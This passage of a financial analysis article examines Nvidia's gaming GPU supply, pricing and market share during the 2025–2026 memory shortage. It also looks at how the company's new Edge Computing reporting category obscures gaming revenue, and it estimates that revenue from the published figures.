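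Shipments of discrete GPUs, the separate kind that Nvidia sells for gaming, rose by 12.2% to about 20 million, including GPUs for both laptops and graphics cards. Since desktop shipments fell overall, laptops probably accounted for most of the increase. Some gamers may have bought a laptop because a desktop card had become too expensive, but shipments to PC makers can't show whether they did. Laptop makers also had good reason to stock up before prices rose again, and Nvidia said that high prices were slowing consumer PC sales that summer.

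Switching to another brand didn't help buyers much. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia had 92% of the market for graphics cards, AMD 7% and Intel 1%, according to TechSpot. In the next quarter, as memory prices rose sharply, Nvidia gained 1.6 percentage points and AMD lost the same amount, while Intel's share didn't change. AMD needs graphics memory from the same makers as Nvidia. It confirmed in the summer that it would raise prices again, and Faisal reports that from October it cut supplies to its partners in China by 20–50%. An AMD card could still be the better buy in some shops, but AMD could hardly replace millions of missing GeForce cards.

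In November, some card makers in China were steering distributors towards two much older cards, the RTX 3050 (launched in 2022) and the RTX 3060 (2021), according to TechPowerUp and Faisal. Both use GDDR6, and Samsung makes their GPUs on an older process, so they need neither GDDR7 nor the TSMC wafers that Nvidia wants for AI chips. They are slower than the RTX 50 cards and lack some of their features for raising frame rates. The supply of GDDR6 was also shrinking, so the older cards could fill gaps on the shelves for a while but were unlikely to be a lasting substitute.

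## What later results show about gaming revenue

In February, Stacy Rasgon asked whether Nvidia's gaming revenue could still grow in fiscal 2027. It would have to exceed $16,042 million to do so, but Nvidia stopped publishing the figure after that month's results, so outsiders have had to estimate it from a broader category.

Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of 52, which makes the test slightly easier to pass. If gaming earned as much per week as in fiscal 2026, its revenue for the year would be about $16.35 billion. An increase of less than about 2% would therefore not mean that weekly revenue had grown.

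### The move to Edge Computing

Until January 2026, Nvidia reported revenue separately for data centres, gaming, professional visualization, automotive products, and sales to PC makers and other customers. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, it replaced these five lines with two, Data Center and Edge Computing. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter describes Edge Computing as "devices for agentic and physical AI", including PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and mobile network base stations that also run AI. Agentic AI is software that carries out tasks on its own, and physical AI controls machines such as robots. GeForce cards used only for games don't fit either description very well, but they count as Edge Computing because they go into PCs.

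Nvidia said it changed the categories because its businesses had evolved rapidly and the new ones better reflected its "current and future growth drivers". It also divided Data Center revenue, which made up 92% of the total, between the largest cloud and internet companies and everyone else. Investors therefore got more detail about Data Center and less about Nvidia's other businesses.

Edge Computing appears to be simply the old lines outside data centres added together. Nvidia recalculated its earlier results on the new basis, which gave $4,950 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, $5,647 million for the second and $5,813 million for the fourth. The old lines outside data centres earned $22,201 million that year, which leaves the third quarter:

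$22,201 million − $4,950 million − $5,647 million − $5,813 million = $5,791 million

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Edge Computing revenue was $8.2 billion, up 42% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That increase is consistent with the year-earlier figure of $5,791 million.

| Quarter ending | Edge Computing | From previous quarter | From a year earlier | Gaming |
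|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 October 2025 | $5,791 million | +3% | | $4,265 million |
| 25 January 2026 | $5,813 million | +0.4% | | $3,727 million |
| 26 April 2026 | $6,369 million | +10% | +29% | Not published |
| 26 July 2026 | $7,198 million | +13% | +27% | Not published |
| 25 October 2026 | About $8,200 million | +14% | +42% | Not published |

The combined Edge Computing figure can rise even when gaming revenue falls. In the January quarter, it rose by $22 million although gaming revenue fell by $538 million, because the other revenue it includes grew by $560 million.

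### Does the change hide the gaming business?

*NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* (Andreadis, 2026), an article on the hardware site TweakTown, criticised the August results for leaving gaming out and giving no indication of how gaming revenue was doing. The headline is wrong if "financial report" includes the 10-Q that Nvidia filed on 26 August. In that filing, Nvidia (2026) names GeForce when describing its Graphics segment and comments on consumer PC sales. But Andreadis is right about the important part, since the filing has no gaming revenue figure.

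Nvidia has some reasonable arguments for the change. Gaming was only 5.5% of revenue in the last quarter for which Nvidia reported it separately, and gaming already overlapped with AI. A year earlier, Nvidia had put its gaming news under the heading "Gaming and AI PC". When Nvidia sells to a board partner, it also can't tell whether the eventual owner will use the card for games or AI.

These arguments don't explain why Nvidia combined gaming with workstations and cars, which have quite different customers. Small size can't be the whole reason either, because Nvidia had published automotive revenue for years, and that was only about a seventh of gaming revenue in fiscal 2026. The timing also looks bad, because Nvidia stopped listing gaming revenue separately in the first quarter covered by the February warning.

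Investors lost their most direct way of checking the warning when Nvidia changed its reporting, but there is no good evidence that it made the change to hide weak gaming results. Its data centre revenue had almost doubled in a year, which gave it plenty of other reasons to reorganise its reporting.

### Nvidia's explanations in May and August

In May, Nvidia said "robust Blackwell workstation demand" had driven growth in Edge Computing, though slower consumer PC demand partly offset it. It said high memory and system prices had held back consumers. It gave almost the same explanation in August, but referred to slower consumer PC "sales" instead of "demand".

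The word "offset" implies that consumer PC sales fell, because even slow growth would have added to Edge Computing's growth. Nvidia also gave one explanation for both the sequential and the year-on-year increase, so a literal reading is that consumer PC revenue fell on both measures in both quarters.

These two sentences are the best evidence in Nvidia's filings that GeForce revenue fell in the first half of fiscal 2027, though companies don't always choose their words carefully. Consumer PC sales also aren't the same as gaming revenue, which includes console chips and cloud gaming as well.

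Nvidia's explanation also changed. In February, Kress described strong demand and too little supply, but by May the company was describing weak demand and high prices. Both explanations can be true. Suppose 100 people want a card at $549 and shops receive only 80. If the shops raise the price until 20 people give up, the card never sells out, and the shortage looks like weak demand.

A shortage of cards must have been a large part of the problem for expensive desktop models, because the cheapest RTX 5080 cost twice its launch price by October. High prices for other parts, such as ordinary memory, can also put people off buying a gaming PC, but if that had been the main problem, sellers would have had to discount unsold graphics cards. For laptops and cheaper PCs, the price of the whole system may have mattered more.

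In August, Nvidia wrote that it was "currently experiencing certain supply constraints", but the passage was about shipping Blackwell and Rubin systems, not gaming. The overview of recent developments in the May filing doesn't mention gaming supply either. The shortage had not necessarily ended, though, and in October Nvidia told IGN that supply of the RTX 5080 was constrained.

### How much gaming could have earned in the autumn

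Gaming revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was at most $8.2 billion, the total revenue of Edge Computing, which includes gaming. Any narrower estimate depends on how fast Edge Computing's other products grew.

A year earlier, those products had earned $1,526 million, made up of $760 million from professional visualization, $592 million from automotive and $174 million from PC makers and other customers. Gaming revenue could have been no higher than its earlier $4,265 million only if revenue from the other products had grown to at least $3.9 billion, about 2.6 times the year-earlier figure.

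Their revenue had already reached $2,086 million by the January quarter, mainly because sales of professional products had jumped. The next table shows how much they would have had to earn if gaming revenue had then stayed at $3,727 million.

| Quarter ending | Edge Computing | Other products, if gaming stayed at $3,727 million | Growth of other products |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 January 2026 | $5,813 million | $2,086 million (actual) | +37% |
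| 26 April 2026 | $6,369 million | $2,642 million | +27% |
| 26 July 2026 | $7,198 million | $3,471 million | +31% |
| 25 October 2026 | About $8,200 million | About $4,470 million | +29% |

If gaming revenue was below $3,727 million in the July quarter, as Nvidia's explanations suggest, the other products were already earning more than $3,471 million. They needed to grow only about another 13% to reach $3.9 billion in October. It is therefore quite possible that Edge Computing grew by 42% over the year while gaming didn't grow.

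Other evidence suggests gaming did better than that in the autumn. Partners usually stock up before Christmas, and TrendForce had found in July that orders connected with the RTX PRO 6000 were weaker than expected. If the other products had stopped growing in July at $3,471 million, gaming revenue would have been about $4.7 billion in the October quarter. If they had kept growing by 29%, it would have been about $3.7 billion.

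Gaming revenue was probably between $3.7 billion and $4.7 billion. It could have been above that range if console chips sold well in the summer, because the other products would then have brought in less than the table assumes. It could have been below the range if GeForce sales fell sharply.

### What the Graphics segment adds

Nvidia still publishes revenue for its Graphics segment, which contains GeForce and professional workstation GPUs. The segment's revenue grew by 58% from a year earlier in the April quarter and by 46% in the July quarter, much faster than Edge Computing. Because the segment includes workstation GPUs, this growth doesn't necessarily mean that gaming was booming.

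| Quarter ending | Graphics segment | Edge Computing | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 27 April 2025 | $4,473 million | $4,950 million | −$477 million |
| 27 July 2025 | $5,412 million | $5,647 million | −$235 million |
| 26 April 2026 | $7,065 million | $6,369 million | +$696 million |
| 26 July 2026 | $7,922 million | $7,198 million | +$724 million |

By 2026, however, Graphics revenue had become larger than Edge Computing revenue, even though Edge Computing also includes cars, which Nvidia reports in its other segment rather than in Graphics. Nvidia must therefore have counted at least about $700 million of Graphics revenue each quarter as Data Center revenue. It doesn't name the products, but the server version of the RTX PRO 6000 is a likely candidate.

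Graphics revenue rose by $2,592 million over the year to the April quarter, and Edge Computing revenue rose by $1,419 million. Unless sales of automotive and other non-graphics products fell, at least $1.2 billion of the increase in Graphics came from products that Nvidia counts under Data Center. So nearly half of the growth in Graphics revenue probably had nothing to do with gaming PCs. If those products were mostly server cards, they were also using a growing amount of GDDR7.

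The segment also became more profitable. Its operating income was 49% of revenue in the July quarter, up from 41% a year earlier, even though memory had become much more expensive. Nvidia must have raised prices, sold a larger share of high-margin products or spread its fixed costs over more revenue, and may have done all three.

S&P Global (2026) puts the gross margin for gaming in the same quarter at 58.46%, about 1.5 percentage points above expectations. If that is right, higher memory costs hurt gaming margins less than analysts had feared. But Nvidia doesn't report a gross margin for gaming in its filing, so the figure is probably an estimate and less exact than its two decimal places suggest.

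### Why revenue is a poor measure of supply

Even an exact gaming figure wouldn't show how many GPUs Nvidia had supplied, because revenue also depends on price:

gaming GPU revenue = GPUs shipped × average revenue per GPU

If Nvidia sold 40 million gaming GPUs at an average of $400 in one year and 34 million at $480 in the next, its gaming revenue would rise from $16.0 billion to $16.3 billion. That would pass Rasgon's growth test even though there was a serious shortage and gamers got 15% fewer GPUs.

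Similarly, PC Partner's revenue from making cards for other companies rose in the first half of 2026 while the number of cards fell. Nvidia's average revenue per GPU would also rise, even if its prices stayed the same, if it used scarce memory for RTX 5080s instead of RTX 5070 Tis.

Nvidia hasn't said how much its own GeForce prices rose. In its May filing, it wrote that it had sometimes raised prices for certain products because suppliers had raised theirs, but also that its prices generally don't follow short-term changes in costs. By the autumn, memory had been getting more expensive for about a year, which is too long to count as a short-term change.

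A fall in revenue wouldn't prove that supply had fallen, either, because Nvidia may have stopped selling memory with some of its GPUs.

### Could gaming still grow in fiscal 2027?

If gaming revenue was at most $3,727 million in each of the first two quarters, it was at most $7,454 million for the half-year. To match fiscal 2026, it would then have to reach at least $8,588 million in the second half, an average of about $4.3 billion a quarter.

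How hard that would be depends on gaming revenue in the October quarter. If it were $4.7 billion, gaming would need about $3.9 billion in the winter quarter. If it were $3.7 billion, gaming would need about $4.9 billion. The winter quarter has 14 weeks, so these targets equal about $3.6 billion and $4.5 billion in a normal quarter. $3.6 billion is slightly less than gaming earned the previous winter, and $4.5 billion is more than it earned in any quarter of fiscal 2026.

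Growth was therefore still possible in early December 2026, but it probably required good autumn sales and higher prices. Chinese distributors reported a supply cut of 20–30% for November to January, a period that covers most of the winter quarter. If the report was accurate and Nvidia made similar cuts elsewhere, the higher target would be very difficult to reach.

As in February, Nvidia's forecast was too broad to indicate gaming revenue. The company expected total revenue of $130 billion for the winter quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That margin is larger than gaming's last published quarterly revenue.
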